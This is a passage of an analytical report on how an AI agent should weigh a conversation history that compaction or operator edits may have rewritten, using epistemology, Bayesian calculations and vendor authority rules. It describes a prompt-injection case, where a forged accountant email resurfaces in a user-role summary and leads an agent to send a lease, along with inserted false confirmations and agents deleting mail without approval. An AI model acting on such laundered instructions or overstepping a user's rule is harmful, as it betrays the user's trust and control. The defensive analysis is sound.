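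His view combines two claims. According to Synchronicity, what a person should believe at a given time doesn't depend directly on what she believed at other times. Her past can matter only through its effect on her present state of mind. According to Impartiality, her information about her own earlier beliefs plays the same role as her information about other people's beliefs. Sarah Moss defended a closely related view in 2015.

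Hedden supports this with a case in which a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds an exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers dispute whether either copy is the same person as the original. Hedden thinks the copy in Los Angeles can work out what to believe without settling the dispute, because only her present evidence matters.

This conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for updating on new evidence:

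$$P_1(H) = P_0(H \mid E)$$

A person who learns $E$ should be as confident in $H$ as she previously was in $H$ on the assumption that $E$ is true. This rule connects two times in one person's life, so whether it applies to the copy depends on whether the copy is the original woman. Hedden rejects the rule because it depends on personal identity in this way, and would replace it with a rule about what a person's current evidence supports.

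Developers create similar cases when they copy a history and run two agents from it, or switch models halfway through a task. If Hedden is right, the agent has to judge how reliable the report of the mailbox search is, and doesn't have to decide whether it is "really" the one that did the search. The faithful summary comes from a compactor with some record of accuracy. The prefill comes from a program that had no information about the messages' contents. The edited turn combines the agent's own observation with someone else's change, and the word "I" at the start isn't evidence that either part is true.

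The argument for Impartiality is that beliefs should depend on matters connected with truth. A past belief supports a claim only if the person who held it was in a good position to know, whether that person was oneself or someone else. Hedden also cites David Christensen, who reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in 2000. Shared identity can still be useful information, because an agent that knows its own model wrote an earlier message may also know what mistakes that model tends to make.

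Podgorski (2016) accepts that Impartiality is well motivated but disputes Synchronicity. Reasoning takes time, and he argues that rules of rationality can apply to the whole process as well as to its separate moments. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that Podgorski's examples are unconvincing. He concedes that rationality may place requirements on processes such as reasoning, but thinks they would derive from more basic requirements on single moments.

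The dispute matters when compaction interrupts a long argument. Suppose an agent has reached step 12 of a calculation, and the summary keeps only the result. On Burge's account of memory, a person could carry on from step 12, still justified by her original proof. On Hedden's view, the agent should ask how well its present evidence, including the quality of the summary, supports the result. Since the summary leaves out the working, the agent has a good reason to redo the calculation if its next action is hard to undo.

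### Trusting a record in order to check it

If an agent treated its whole history as testimony and refused to rely on any part of it without supporting evidence, it could never start, because that evidence would be part of the history too. Even if it has tested the compactor ten times, it learns the results of those tests through its history. People have the same problem with memory, since a person checking whether her memory is reliable has to remember the earlier occasions when she checked it. Philosophers still debate whether memory can be shown to be reliable in general, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* discusses the question at the end of its survey.

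Some trust without proof is therefore unavoidable, and Burge's default permission to accept what one reads is a reasonable place to start. This argument supports trusting the history as a whole, but it doesn't show that the agent should trust every passage equally or keep trusting one that conflicts with the rest. Hedden's approach works better for a single doubtful sentence, because the agent can ask who probably wrote it and what that writer could have known.

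Agents also have some ways of checking that people lack. A person has to recall two memories to compare them, while a model can read two passages of its history in a single step. For example, it can compare the claim "I checked all 1,900 messages" with the list of tool calls, if both are still in its history. If compaction has removed the tool calls, the agent can still open 20 messages from the mailbox at random. If 200 of the 1,900 came from real people, the sample would miss all of them only about 11% of the time. The agent would have to trust the tool results, but it wouldn't need to know who wrote the claim.

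## How much to believe a record that may have been rewritten

An agent can use probability theory to turn its judgment of how a doubtful passage came to be written into a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. It can then weigh the harm of acting on a false belief against the trouble of asking the user.

### Updating on how the record came about

Let $E$ be a past event, such as the user setting a rule, and let $R$ be the record that the agent now reads. Bayes's theorem gives

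$$P(E \mid R) = \frac{P(E)\,P(R \mid E)}{P(E)\,P(R \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(R \mid \text{not } E)}$$

After the agent reads a record $R$, its credence in an event $E$ is proportional to $P(E)$ times $P(R \mid E)$. $P(E)$ is its credence before reading, and $P(R \mid E)$ is the chance that the whole writing process would produce this record if the event had happened. That process includes the compactor, any background job that revises notes, and anyone who edits messages afterwards.

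In this formula, $R$ means "this process gave me this text", not that the text is true. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that the user confirmed a deletion at 2:10, and then reads "The user confirmed the deletion at 2:10". If it knows that the compactor writes such a sentence in 90% of sessions where the user confirmed and in 1% of the others, its credence should rise to 0.99. If it knows that a program adds the sentence to every session, its credence should stay at 0.5. Taking the sentence as true would raise its credence to 1 in both cases.

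### A summary that mentions no rule

The same formula applies to things a record leaves out. Suppose the mailbox agent resumes from a summary that contains no rule about deleting, and that 30% of users who request this kind of job set one. To keep the calculation simple, assume that compactors never invent rules. If a rule survives compaction with probability $r$, the agent's credence that the user set one is

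$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{none mentioned}) = \frac{0.30\,(1 - r)}{0.30\,(1 - r) + 0.70}$$

If $r$ is 17%, the average in the compaction tests by Wang and colleagues, the credence is 0.249 divided by 0.949, or about 0.26. The agent has learned almost nothing from the rule's absence, because such a compactor would probably have omitted the rule even if it existed. If $r$ is 90%, the credence falls to 0.04.

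The right action also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose asking the user a question is a loss of 1 and a wrongful deletion is a loss of 50. Deleting without asking then has an expected loss of 50 times the credence, so the agent should ask whenever its credence is above 0.02, which it is in both cases.

| Share of rules that survive | Credence that the user set one | Expected cost of deleting without asking |
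|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.26 | 13.1 |
| 28.6% | 0.23 | 11.7 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 2.1 |
| 98% | 0.01 | 0.4 |

The 28.6% is the best result from a further test by Wang and colleagues. They collected 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub software issues, then compacted the long coding sessions of agents that had worked on those issues. The retention rate of about 90% comes from agent sessions of only 10,000 tokens. The 98% comes from one model and prompt on research runs. It is the only rate in the table high enough to justify deleting without asking first, because the break-even point is about 95%.

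These results depend on the assumed numbers. If only 5% of users set such a rule, the agent should still ask when the compactor keeps 17% of rules, but not when it keeps 90%. The same is true if the mail program keeps deleted messages in a trash folder, so that the harm from a mistake falls from 50 to 5. Allowing for invented rules makes little difference. If a compactor that keeps 17% of real rules also invented a rule in 1% of the sessions that had none, a rule in the summary would be real about 88% of the time, and checking it with the user would take little effort.

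Agents in experiments often treat a missing rule as permission. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the summary omitted the user's instruction not to act in 75 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted email without approval in 28 of those 75 sessions, compared with 2 of the 25 where the instruction survived. If the agent had started with a 30% credence that the user had given such an instruction, and assumed that summaries keep these instructions 25% of the time, its credence after reading a summary without one should still have been 24%, far above the threshold for asking.

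### Shangri-La

In 2003 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a case in which, he argued, a person shouldn't be convinced by his own memory even though it is accurate. A traveller is going to Shangri-La, where the law forbids visitors to know which road they took. A fair coin sends him by the mountains if it lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. The guardians leave mountain travellers alone, but if he comes by the sea, they replace his memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. He knows all this in advance.

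The coin lands heads. On the mountain road he is certain of this, since he can see the mountains. He arrives, and nobody touches his memory. Arntzenius argues that his credence in heads should now drop to one half, because he would have had mountain memories either way:

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{mountain memories}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.5$$

An operator's software could put an agent in the same position. Suppose a program checks each session before it resumes and, if the history has no message from the user confirming the deletion, inserts one worded exactly as hers would have been. When the user really does confirm, the program changes nothing, and the agent reads her actual message. But the agent would have read the same words if she had never replied, so if it knows how the program works, reading them shouldn't change its credence that she confirmed.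 A signature that only the user's mail app can make would let the message count as evidence again, because the program couldn't forge it.

Few editors would be so thorough. If the program inserts a false confirmation in a share $q$ of the sessions that lack one, and half of all users confirm, the credence becomes

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\,q}$$

This is 0.91 when $q$ is 10% and 0.99 when $q$ is 1%. With the costs from the mailbox example, the agent should ask again in the first case and can go ahead in the second.

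Some philosophers reject Arntzenius's answer. In *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, Wolfgang Schwarz writes that the case raises the question of whether people should fit their beliefs only to the evidence they have now or also to evidence they had earlier. In *What if I went by the Sea?*, he holds that the mountain traveller should stay confident, even though the traveller would have had the same evidence after a sea journey. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, uses a variant of the case to argue that two people can be in the same present state and still have different evidence. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, although he remembers neither the event nor learning about it. In his view, a fact like this can be evidence he has retained and can start reasoning from, without having to infer it from how things seem to him now.

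Even if Weatherson is right about people, an agent can't use the distinction. A model receives the same tokens whether a confirmation is genuine or an identical forgery, so it assigns the same probabilities to every next action. No instruction could make it delete in one case and ask in the other. Whoever decides how the model should behave has to choose one policy for both cases, and the right probability to give each case when making that choice is one half.

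### When a certainty disappears

The traveller's change of mind breaks conditionalization, the standard updating rule that Hedden rejects. Written as a fraction, the rule is

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P_{\text{old}}(H \mid E) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(H \text{ and } E)}{P_{\text{old}}(E)}$$

If a person is already certain of $H$, then "$H$ and $E$" is as probable as $E$ alone, so the fraction equals 1 and no evidence can lower that certainty. The traveller was certain of heads on the mountain road, so conditionalization requires him to stay certain in Shangri-La.

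Ordinary forgetting causes the same problem. Smith (2013), in a review of *Quitting Certainties*, gives the example of someone who rolls a six, sees the result, and a year later has forgotten it. Her credence that she rolled a six should go back to 1/6, but conditionalization requires it to stay at 1. Smith thinks forgetting may be a failing but isn't irrational. A variant of conditionalization that Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965 lets people learn from experience without becoming certain of anything, but it can't lower a certainty either.

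An agent could not follow the standard rule. After reading "do not delete anything until I confirm" in its history, the agent can be certain that the user wrote this. If compaction then removes the sentence, the rule requires the agent to remain certain of something it can no longer read.

#### Titelbaum's repair

Michael Titelbaum proposed a replacement, Generalized Conditionalization, in *Unlearning What You Have Learned* (2007), and developed it in his 2013 book *Quitting Certainties*. It compares an earlier time $j$ with a later time $k$:

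$$P_k(H \mid \text{certainties lost since } j) = P_j(H \mid \text{certainties gained by } k)$$

If the person has lost no certainties, the left side is her new credence in $H$, and the formula reduces to ordinary conditionalization. If she has lost some, the formula restricts only what she should believe supposing they are true.

The rule works for any two times, so the traveller can compare his arrival with the moment before the coin toss. He is still certain of everything he was certain of then. He has gained memories of the mountains, but he expected those whichever way the coin landed. His credence in heads should therefore be the same as before the toss. D'Alfonso (2014), another review of the book, reports this result for the case.

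Applying the updating rule to the mailbox example gives the same answer as the earlier calculation. Before the session, the agent's credence that the user would set a rule is 0.30. It is 1 while the agent can read her message. After compaction, the agent has lost that certainty but has learned that the summary mentions no rule. Updating the original 0.30 on that fact gives 0.26, regardless of the period of certainty in between.

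Suppose that just before compaction the agent thought it 90% likely that the user would want to see a list of the newsletters. Just after compaction, it should still think that, if she set the rule, there is a 90% chance she would want the list, provided the summary contains nothing that bears on the question. The agent is no longer certain what she wrote, but it has no reason to change its view of what such a rule would mean.

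Wilson (2014), reviewing *Quitting Certainties*, explains that the rule rests on what Titelbaum calls suppositional consistency, the idea that a fact should have the same bearing on other questions whether a person is certain of it or only supposes it. Wilson adds that, if there is one correct credence for any body of evidence, the rule is essentially equivalent to an older approach, in which a person always conditions one fixed set of starting credences on whatever she is certain of at the time. The older approach fits an agent's situation fairly well, since the same trained model reads a possibly different history at each step.

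#### Objections to the repair

Smith's main objection is that people usually forget gradually. As a person's memory of the die fades, her credence in a six should decline slowly. On Titelbaum's rule, it drops from 1 to 1/6 as soon as she stops being certain, if nothing else relevant has changed. A defender could answer that she is still certain she seems to remember a six, which could support a credence of perhaps 0.99. But when she loses that second certainty, her credence drops from 0.99 to 1/6, and the defender needs a third certainty to prevent the drop. Titelbaum doesn't claim that his framework fits every case, and Smith thinks gradual forgetting may be a case it doesn't fit. Jeffrey's rule allows gradual changes but can't lower a credence of 1, and Smith knew of no framework that could do both.

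The objection matters less for an agent, because compaction is sudden and can remove a rule from the history between one step and the next. Even when a rule weakens over several rewrites, from "ask before deleting" to "prefers to be consulted", the agent can be certain of the exact words it has at each step.

Wilson points out a limitation that is more serious in practice. Titelbaum's framework gives necessary but not sufficient conditions for being rational, and a more detailed model of the situation can reverse its verdicts. The mailbox calculation treats all summaries that contain no rule alike, but according to the invented summary earlier in this report, the agent had also found 1,900 newsletters and deleted none, which is some evidence that it was waiting for permission. If agents leave newsletters undeleted at this stage in 90% of sessions with a rule and 30% of sessions without one,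 the credence that there was a rule rises from 0.26 to 0.52.

*person moments make sense of anthropics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no new rule is needed. It treats a person's earlier beliefs as "just another source of information", which the person updates on in the usual way. This again gives 0.26 for the mailbox, so an agent's developers don't have to settle which account is correct.

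### Writing notes for a later self

An agent that expects to lose part of its history can first write a note for the later agent. The note's usefulness depends on how that agent reads it, so the writing and the reading have to be planned together.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) provides a way to analyze this. A decision maker has imperfect recall if she forgets something she knew or did, so that she can't tell apart two situations even though she had different information or took different actions on the way to them. Compaction has this effect when two different histories lead to the same summary. A strategy must then assign the same action to both situations.

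The best-known example in the paper is an absentminded driver planning his trip home at night. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he takes neither he ends up at a motel (worth 1). At an exit he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one. If his plan must be the same every time, the best he can do is never exit, which is worth 1. If he can randomize, he should exit with probability 1/3, which is worth

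$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \times 1 = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

Piccione and Rubinstein rule out any external aid that would help the driver keep track of the exits. If he could mark his hand at the first exit, he would get home every time, which would raise his expected payoff from 4/3 to 4. An agent that can't tell from its summary whether it has already sent an email could similarly benefit from a note.

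The driver case is also a puzzle about changing plans. Suppose he can't randomize and has decided never to exit. When he reaches an exit, he thinks there is a 50% chance it's the second, so exiting now seems to be worth 2, which is better than the motel. But if he reasons like this at every exit, he'll leave at the first one and get 0. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox, while Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that a careful analysis of the planning and action stages shows no inconsistency. Either way, an agent shouldn't judge a step as if its choice there were unconnected to its choices at other steps that look the same. For instance, an agent that can't see whether it has already asked for permission might ask again after every compaction.

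#### Matching the writer to the reader

The paper mentions an interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell, from 1957, that fits agents especially well. The decision maker is an organization whose members have the same interests but act at different times, and the strategy is the set of instructions they receive. The agent before compaction and the agent after it can be two such members. Suppose that recording a rule costs 0.1, and keep the other numbers from the mailbox. If notes always survive, the average cost of each combination is:

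| Earlier agent | Later agent | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Records any rule | Asks only if the note contains a rule | 0.33 |
| Records nothing | Always asks | 1.00 |
| Records any rule | Always asks | 1.03 |
| Records nothing | Deletes unless the note contains a rule | 15.00 |

The first combination takes the least effort, but the second can persist too. If the later agent always asks, the earlier one wastes effort by recording rules. If the earlier agent records nothing, the later one would be reckless to stop asking. Piccione and Rubinstein describe the same difficulty for a person who forgets her first move. Each of her "selves" acts sensibly given what the other does, but together they do worse than they could. An operator can avoid this by giving both agents their instructions at the same time.

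The last row is the dangerous one, and it resembles the failures in the inbox experiment. The later agent assumed that if the record contained no rule, none existed, but the compactor didn't record rules reliably enough to justify that assumption.

This analysis applies only when the compactor and the later agent have the same aims. If the operator tells the compactor to save as many tokens as possible, their aims differ, and the agent should infer less from what the summary leaves out.

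### A field for standing constraints

One way to fix the convention is to require every summary to include a field for standing constraints, which the compactor must fill with either the rules or the word "none". If an ordinary summary lists no rules, there may have been none, or the compactor may not have checked for any. With the field, "none" indicates that the compactor checked. If the field itself is missing, something went wrong, and the agent's credence should stay near 0.30.

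The less often the compactor writes "none" when there was a rule, the more the agent can rely on that word. If the compactor makes this mistake for 2% of rules, the agent's credence that there was a rule is 0.01 after reading "none", and the agent can delete without asking. If the error rate is 10%, the credence is 0.04 and the agent should ask.

Such a field already exists. The coding agent Pi and OpenClaw use the same compaction prompt, which requires a "Constraints & Preferences" section and tells the compactor to write "(none)" there if the user mentioned none. In the compaction tests, gpt-oss-120b with this prompt kept 36% of rules in agent sessions and none in long chats. A reader who found "(none)" would have a credence of about 0.21 that the user had set a rule in an agent session, and about 0.30 in a long chat. (These figures are approximate, because Wang and colleagues measured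 whether a rule appeared anywhere in the summary and didn't report how often the field read "(none)".) When they added an instruction to Anthropic's prompt to preserve every constraint the user had set for the session, retention in the chats stayed below 40%.

A required field therefore helps only if something reliable fills it in. Wang and colleagues built a separate program to read each user message, and it caught 90% to 95% of rules. If that program reported "none", the credence would be 0.02 to 0.04, at or just above the threshold for asking.

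Operators could improve on this by planting known rules in test sessions, counting how many the program misses, and including the miss rate in the field. An entry such as "None found in messages 1 to 640; this program misses about 1 rule in 20" would give the agent what it needs for the calculation.

### Unknown error rates and repeated summaries

Without such an entry, an agent seldom knows how reliable its compactor is. Even the best one tested retained 98% of rules with one kind of history and 7% with another. An agent can still do the calculation by averaging over the possibilities. If it thinks a 98% compactor and a 7% compactor are equally likely, a rule has a 47.5% chance of going missing, and the agent's credence that a rule existed is 0.17 after it reads a summary without one. Nearly all of the chance of a missing rule comes from the worse compactor, so an agent that is unsure about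 its compactor should usually ask.

Having several summaries doesn't solve the problem, because they aren't independent. *pi vcc* explains that in Pi, for example, later rounds merge new material into the existing summary. If the first summary dropped a rule, the rule's absence from the second adds no evidence that it never existed.

A rule's absence from a summary can be weaker evidence that it never existed after more rounds of compaction, since each round is another chance to lose it. In the ProgramBench runs, summaries still stated about 69% of the original rules after the first compaction and 36% after the tenth. If an agent starts with a 30% credence that a rule existed and reads a summary without one, its credence should fall to 12% after one compaction but only to 22% after ten. If it wrongly treated ten summaries as ten separate checks, its credence would fall to almost zero and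 it would delete the mail. A second record does add evidence if its writer worked from the original messages, as a background agent that reads saved transcripts would.

An agent could also doubt its record too much. Asking about each of 2,000 emails would do far more harm than one wrongful deletion. In an earlier experiment, a warning about inserted text led Claude Opus 4.5 to abandon 12% of its own genuine answers. The threshold for asking is the harm of a question divided by the harm of a mistake, so it rises as mistakes become less harmful. If a question has a harm of 1 and filing a receipt in the wrong folder has a harm of 0.5, the threshold is 2. No credence can exceed 1, so the agent should never ask about receipts. For deletions, it can ask once when it resumes whether the user set any rules, and save her answer where the next compaction won't rewrite it.

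## Instructions, approvals and promises in rewritten history

Even when an agent is certain that a sentence is in its history, whether the sentence binds it depends on who issued it and whether that person was entitled to. For example, an agent that opens an email containing "Delete everything older than a year" has not been instructed to delete anything. Summaries and edits often remove the information about who issued a sentence and with what authority, or replace it with a misleading label.

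### Summaries in the user's role

Some programs store a summary as an assistant message, but Anthropic recommends that developers who write their own summarizers put the summary and the next instruction in a single user message. Anthropic trains Claude models on long tasks in this format, so they should be used to continuing from it. But the whole message is then labeled as the user's, even though it includes text that the user didn't write and has probably never seen, including the summarizer's account of other people's email.

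Suppose the mailbox agent opens a message from the accountant that reads "Please send the signed lease to our new address." The user has asked only for a tidy mailbox, so the agent files the message. Hours later, the compactor ends its summary with "Still to do: send the signed lease to the accountant's new address." The program adds "Carry on" and sends both as a user message. An agent that relies only on a message's role to decide who is asking will take this as the user's request and send the lease, even if the email came from a fraudster posing as the accountant.

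A message's role is a weak guide to who wrote it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, defines the user role as "input from end users, or a catch-all for data we want to provide", so a user message may contain nothing a user wrote. Yet OpenAI also wants its models to treat unquoted text in such a message as a possible instruction with the user's authority.

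Putting the summary in an assistant message or inside quotation marks causes the opposite problem, because OpenAI gives no authority to assistant messages or to quoted text in any message. Suppose the summary contains "The user wants to confirm every deletion". Taken literally, OpenAI's rules then give that instruction no authority, even though it came from the user. A summary mixes instructions with information, so no single level of authority suits all of it.

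UK AISI's Inspect avoids most of this by keeping the user's first instructions in her own messages, so the summary mainly has to supply information.

### Why a rewrite can't raise authority

A better rule goes by the source of each statement and ignores the role of the message that contains it. A statement in a summary has at most the authority of the passage it came from. If it depends on several passages, the one with the least authority sets the limit:

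$$A(p) \le \min_{s \in D(p)} A(s)$$

Here $A$ is the level of authority, $p$ is the statement, and $D(p)$ is the set of passages $p$ depends on. The accountant's email has no authority over the agent, so "send the signed lease" has none either, whatever message role it appears under. This is because a compactor only reports what happened, and reporting a request doesn't make it a new order.

A related rule in computer security comes from the integrity model that Kenneth Biba described in 1977. In one version, a program that reads untrusted data can no longer write trusted data. If this rule applied to a compactor that had read 300 emails, its entire summary would lack authority, including the user's ban on deletions. The limit therefore has to apply to each statement separately, so the compactor has to record where each one came from.

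Delegation fits the formula if $D(p)$ counts the delegated source at the user's level for the delegated subject. Suppose the user writes, "File the building manager's notices the way he asks," and his email asks for a folder called Building. OpenAI allows users to delegate authority to tool output in this way, so the agent should create the folder. The summary's line "File notices under Building" then has the user's authority, although the words come from an email, because her message gave the email that authority before any summary existed.

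An operator who edits a summary can add instructions, because operators have their own authority. If the operator inserts "Do not reply to newsletters", the agent should follow it as the operator's instruction. But if the operator inserts "The user wants the newsletters deleted", that is a claim about the user, and the operator's authority doesn't make it true.

An instruction repeated in a summary also keeps its original date. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level if the two conflict. Suppose the user writes "Clear out the newsletters" at 9:00 and "Don't delete anything until I confirm" at 9:05. At noon, the program keeps her 9:05 message and adds a summary after it that repeats only the 9:00 request. If the agent treats the summary as the newest user message, the request appears to cancel the ban. The agent should treat the request as made at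 9:00, so the ban still applies.

Leaving a rule out of a shortened history doesn't repeal it either. An operator may be entitled to overrule a user, but shortening a history isn't a decision to do so. If compaction drops the user's ban on deleting her mail, an agent that deletes the mail still breaks the ban, even though it doesn't know about it. That ignorance may excuse the agent, but the operator is still responsible for choosing a compactor that loses rules.

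Operators can also raise a rule's authority by accident when they try to protect it. On recent Claude models, an operator can restore a lost rule in a system message, which Anthropic says the model treats like the system prompt. If the message reads "Never delete mail without confirmation from the app", the model could follow it even after the user writes "Fine, just delete them." The operator can avoid this by stating that the rule came from the user and that she can change it: "The user asked this morning to confirm deletions. She can change this at any time."

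### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command that runs from OpenAI's fixed rules down through system messages, developers (called operators in this report) and users to default guidelines. This description follows the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, but no change to the levels of authority. In March 2026, OpenAI still described the chain of command as the core of the Model Spec. Anthropic's constitution ranks principals less strictly and relies more on the model's judgment.

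| Text in the history | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | Above the user's | Like those of a fairly trusted manager |
| Text in a user message that claims to come from the operator | The user's authority, and a question first if the source is unclear and the action costly | The user's level of trust, unless something verifies the claim |
| Files, quoted text and tool results | No authority unless someone delegates it | Information |
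| Results from another agent working for the model | No authority if they arrive as tool results | Information |
| Earlier assistant messages | No authority | No rank among the principals |

OpenAI acknowledges that developers can send assistant messages the model never generated. Assistant messages have no authority, so the model doesn't need to know who wrote one to know that it isn't an order. But an assistant message can change what a user's message means. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London. The model lists its planned bookings and a total budget of $4,000, then asks whether to go ahead.

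If the user answers "Yes", her message gives the authority, but the amount appears only in the model's message. Changing $4,000 to $9,000 there alters what she approved without touching her reply. OpenAI requires the model to keep to the agreed scope unless the original user or developer explicitly approves a change. The requirement doesn't settle whether a developer's silent edits count as approval, but they seem unlikely to count, because an edit that nobody mentions isn't explicit.

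OpenAI also recommends recording the scope in structured fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. If the program stores this record outside the conversation, edits to the chat can't change it, and the compactor doesn't have to paraphrase it.

Anthropic asks Claude to be more careful with text that unlocks behavior than with text that restricts it. For example, if part of a user message claims to come from the operator and asks Claude not to curse, Claude can comply, because it would follow the same request from a user. This asymmetry also suits rewritten histories, where an agent takes little risk by following a doubtful note that tells it to ask before deleting, but needs better evidence before following one that tells it to delete.

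The guidance is less helpful when a confirmation has been inserted. It addresses users who pretend to be the operator, whereas here the operator's program writes on the user's behalf. The operator's higher rank doesn't help, because only the user could have confirmed. Anthropic's treatment of subagents, which are agents that do part of a task for another agent, is a better model. Their output is treated as information, and an agent could treat a compactor's summary the same way, since a compactor does similar work. The agent would then have to disregard the user role that Anthropic's own recommended format gives the summary.

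### A confirmation that the user may not have given

Suppose the mailbox agent resumes and finds an assistant message that reads "The user has confirmed the deletion," but the user's own messages from that part of the session are gone. Several people or programs could have written that sentence.

| Who wrote it | What happened | Did the user approve? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It read her message and noted the answer | Yes, if it understood her |
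| The compactor | It paraphrased "I'll confirm the deletion tonight" | No |
| The operator's program | She pressed a Confirm button in the app | Yes |
| The operator's program | A template adds the sentence to every session | Unknown |
| An employee of the operator | He decided that nobody needed to ask her | No |

An agent shouldn't dismiss a turn just because someone else wrote it. As the Confirm button example shows, the operator can see events that never appear in the conversation, and its program may report them in a message under the agent's name. The agent can't simply accept such a message either, as the template and employee examples show.

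The operator's permission to edit the history covers what text the model receives, but it doesn't let the operator consent for the user. Similarly, a secretary who may correct the minutes of a meeting can fix a misspelled name, but can't record a vote from an absent member. The employee in the last row could, on the company's own authority, tell the agent to delete the newsletters. Whether the agent should obey would then depend on whose mail it is. An employer may have a policy of deleting old messages from work accounts, but the provider of a private mail app has no such claim on a customer's inbox.

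Even a real confirmation covers only what the user was asked about. Anthropic says it checks signatures on reasoning for a similar reason, to stop anyone from taking reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another. An approval can also end up in a different context, as the signed reply about 12 drafts did. The note "the user has confirmed the deletion" doesn't show which deletion she meant. A more useful note would include the number of messages, the time and her exact words.

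By the earlier calculation, an agent that is 95% sure of the confirmation should still ask before deleting. It could archive the newsletters without asking, because the user can restore them. OpenAI recommends much the same in an example where a user asks the model to get rid of old promotional emails. The model offers to archive them and to show her a list of newsletters before unsubscribing.

When the agent asks, it should include what it knows: "I have a note that you confirmed deleting 1,900 newsletters, but I can't see your message. Is that right?" The user can then correct the number as well as the decision.

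### How far to defer to the operator

An agent has good reasons to accept most of what an operator puts in its history. Anthropic compares the agent to a new employee, who assumes that an unusual instruction has a sensible business reason even if nobody explains it. The operator also accepts responsibility for appropriate use when it agrees to Anthropic's policies. An agent that second-guessed its history would make users who had already pressed Confirm do so again, and OpenAI warns that too many approval requests can teach people to approve everything automatically. Models are also poor at recognizing inserted turns, so a suspicious agent would question many genuine ones.

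On the other side, Anthropic gives operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm rises, and doesn't let them turn Claude against the basic interests of the users it serves. The user usually can't see what the operator has inserted, so she can't object until her mail is gone, and the operator may not be watching either. A false confirmation is often likely to be an accident, such as a test message that a developer forgot to remove, and in that case the operator would probably have wanted the agent to ask before acting.

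A refusal protects nobody when the operator wants the mail gone, because the operator controls the mail tool and could delete the messages without the agent. A defender of deference could make this argument, but it doesn't cover accidents, where the agent's question may be the only thing that reveals the mistake.

These arguments support deferring more to an operator's own decisions than to its reports of what a user decided. An operator can make its reports more reliable. For example, it could explain in the system prompt that the app adds a message with the time and the number of emails whenever a user presses Confirm. The agent would then know what a real confirmation looks like and could treat a bare "the user has confirmed" as out of place.

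Controlling access to the tool is safer still. Anthropic's interface lets a developer offer or withdraw a tool partway through a session, for example to unlock one after a user has logged in. The mail app could withhold the delete tool until the user presses Confirm and withdraw it after the approved batch. A stray sentence in the history then couldn't cause a deletion, even if the agent believed it. This depends on the operator's code being correct, but that code is much easier to test than a model's judgment.

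### Promises under the agent's name

Suppose an assistant message in the history reads "I'll check with you before deleting anything", but the current model didn't write it. A previous model may have made the promise, or the operator may have inserted it as a standard reassurance. Deciding whether the agent should keep the promise means considering the agent's own commitment, the user's reliance on the promise and the operator's liability.

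A cheaper model that inherits a mail assistant's session is in a similar position to an employee who takes over a client from a colleague. The client can expect the new employee to keep the colleague's promises, because the colleague made them for the firm. People are normally bound by a promise because they made it, and on that basis the new model has made no commitment if it didn't produce the promise, even one that starts with "I". But the user dealt with the mail assistant rather than a particular model, and she may not know that the model has changed.

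The user's reliance on a promise is a separate reason to keep it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in 1998 that a promise binds because the person making it deliberately leads someone else to count on it. If the user read the reassurance and went out for the evening, she counted on it, whoever wrote it. On Scanlon's account, an inserted promise would bind the operator, who led her to expect that the agent would ask. Since the agent acts for the operator, it should ask.

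| Case | Did this model promise? | Could the user have relied on it? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote the promise and she read it | Yes | Yes | Keep it |
| An earlier model wrote it and she read it | No | Yes | Keep it |
| The operator wrote it and she read it as a reply | No | Yes | Keep it, or tell her beforehand that it can't |
| The operator added it to the history later and never showed her | No | No | Treat it as a possible sign of what the operator wants |
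| She read it and the operator later deleted it | Perhaps | Yes | Take her seriously if she mentions it |

The agent usually can't tell which row it is in. For a promise to ask first, this hardly matters, because the agent can keep it by asking one question. An inserted promise such as "I'll refund the full price" is harder to handle. The agent may have no authority to pay, and a promise in its history doesn't give it any. Without that authority, it shouldn't pay, but it also shouldn't deny that the promise exists. It can tell the customer that the message is there, that it can't approve the refund, and that a person at the company will have to decide.

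The company may well have to honor what the customer read. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned Jake Moffatt, who had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website had told Moffatt that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay the difference and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information.

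The tribunal rejected this. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and saw no reason a customer should check one against the other. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information about a policy, not a promise that someone had inserted or edited. Its reasoning still suggests how such a case might go. Liability depended on what Moffatt read and reasonably relied on, and Moffatt had a screenshot. If an operator later deleted a promise from the agent's history, the customer would still have read it. Arguing that a different model wrote the message would probably fail too, since the tribunal declined to treat the chatbot as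 separate from the airline.

None of this makes the agent liable or shows that it made a commitment. An agent could be right that it never promised anything even if the user has a fair complaint and the operator owes her money.

### Explaining a turn that someone else wrote

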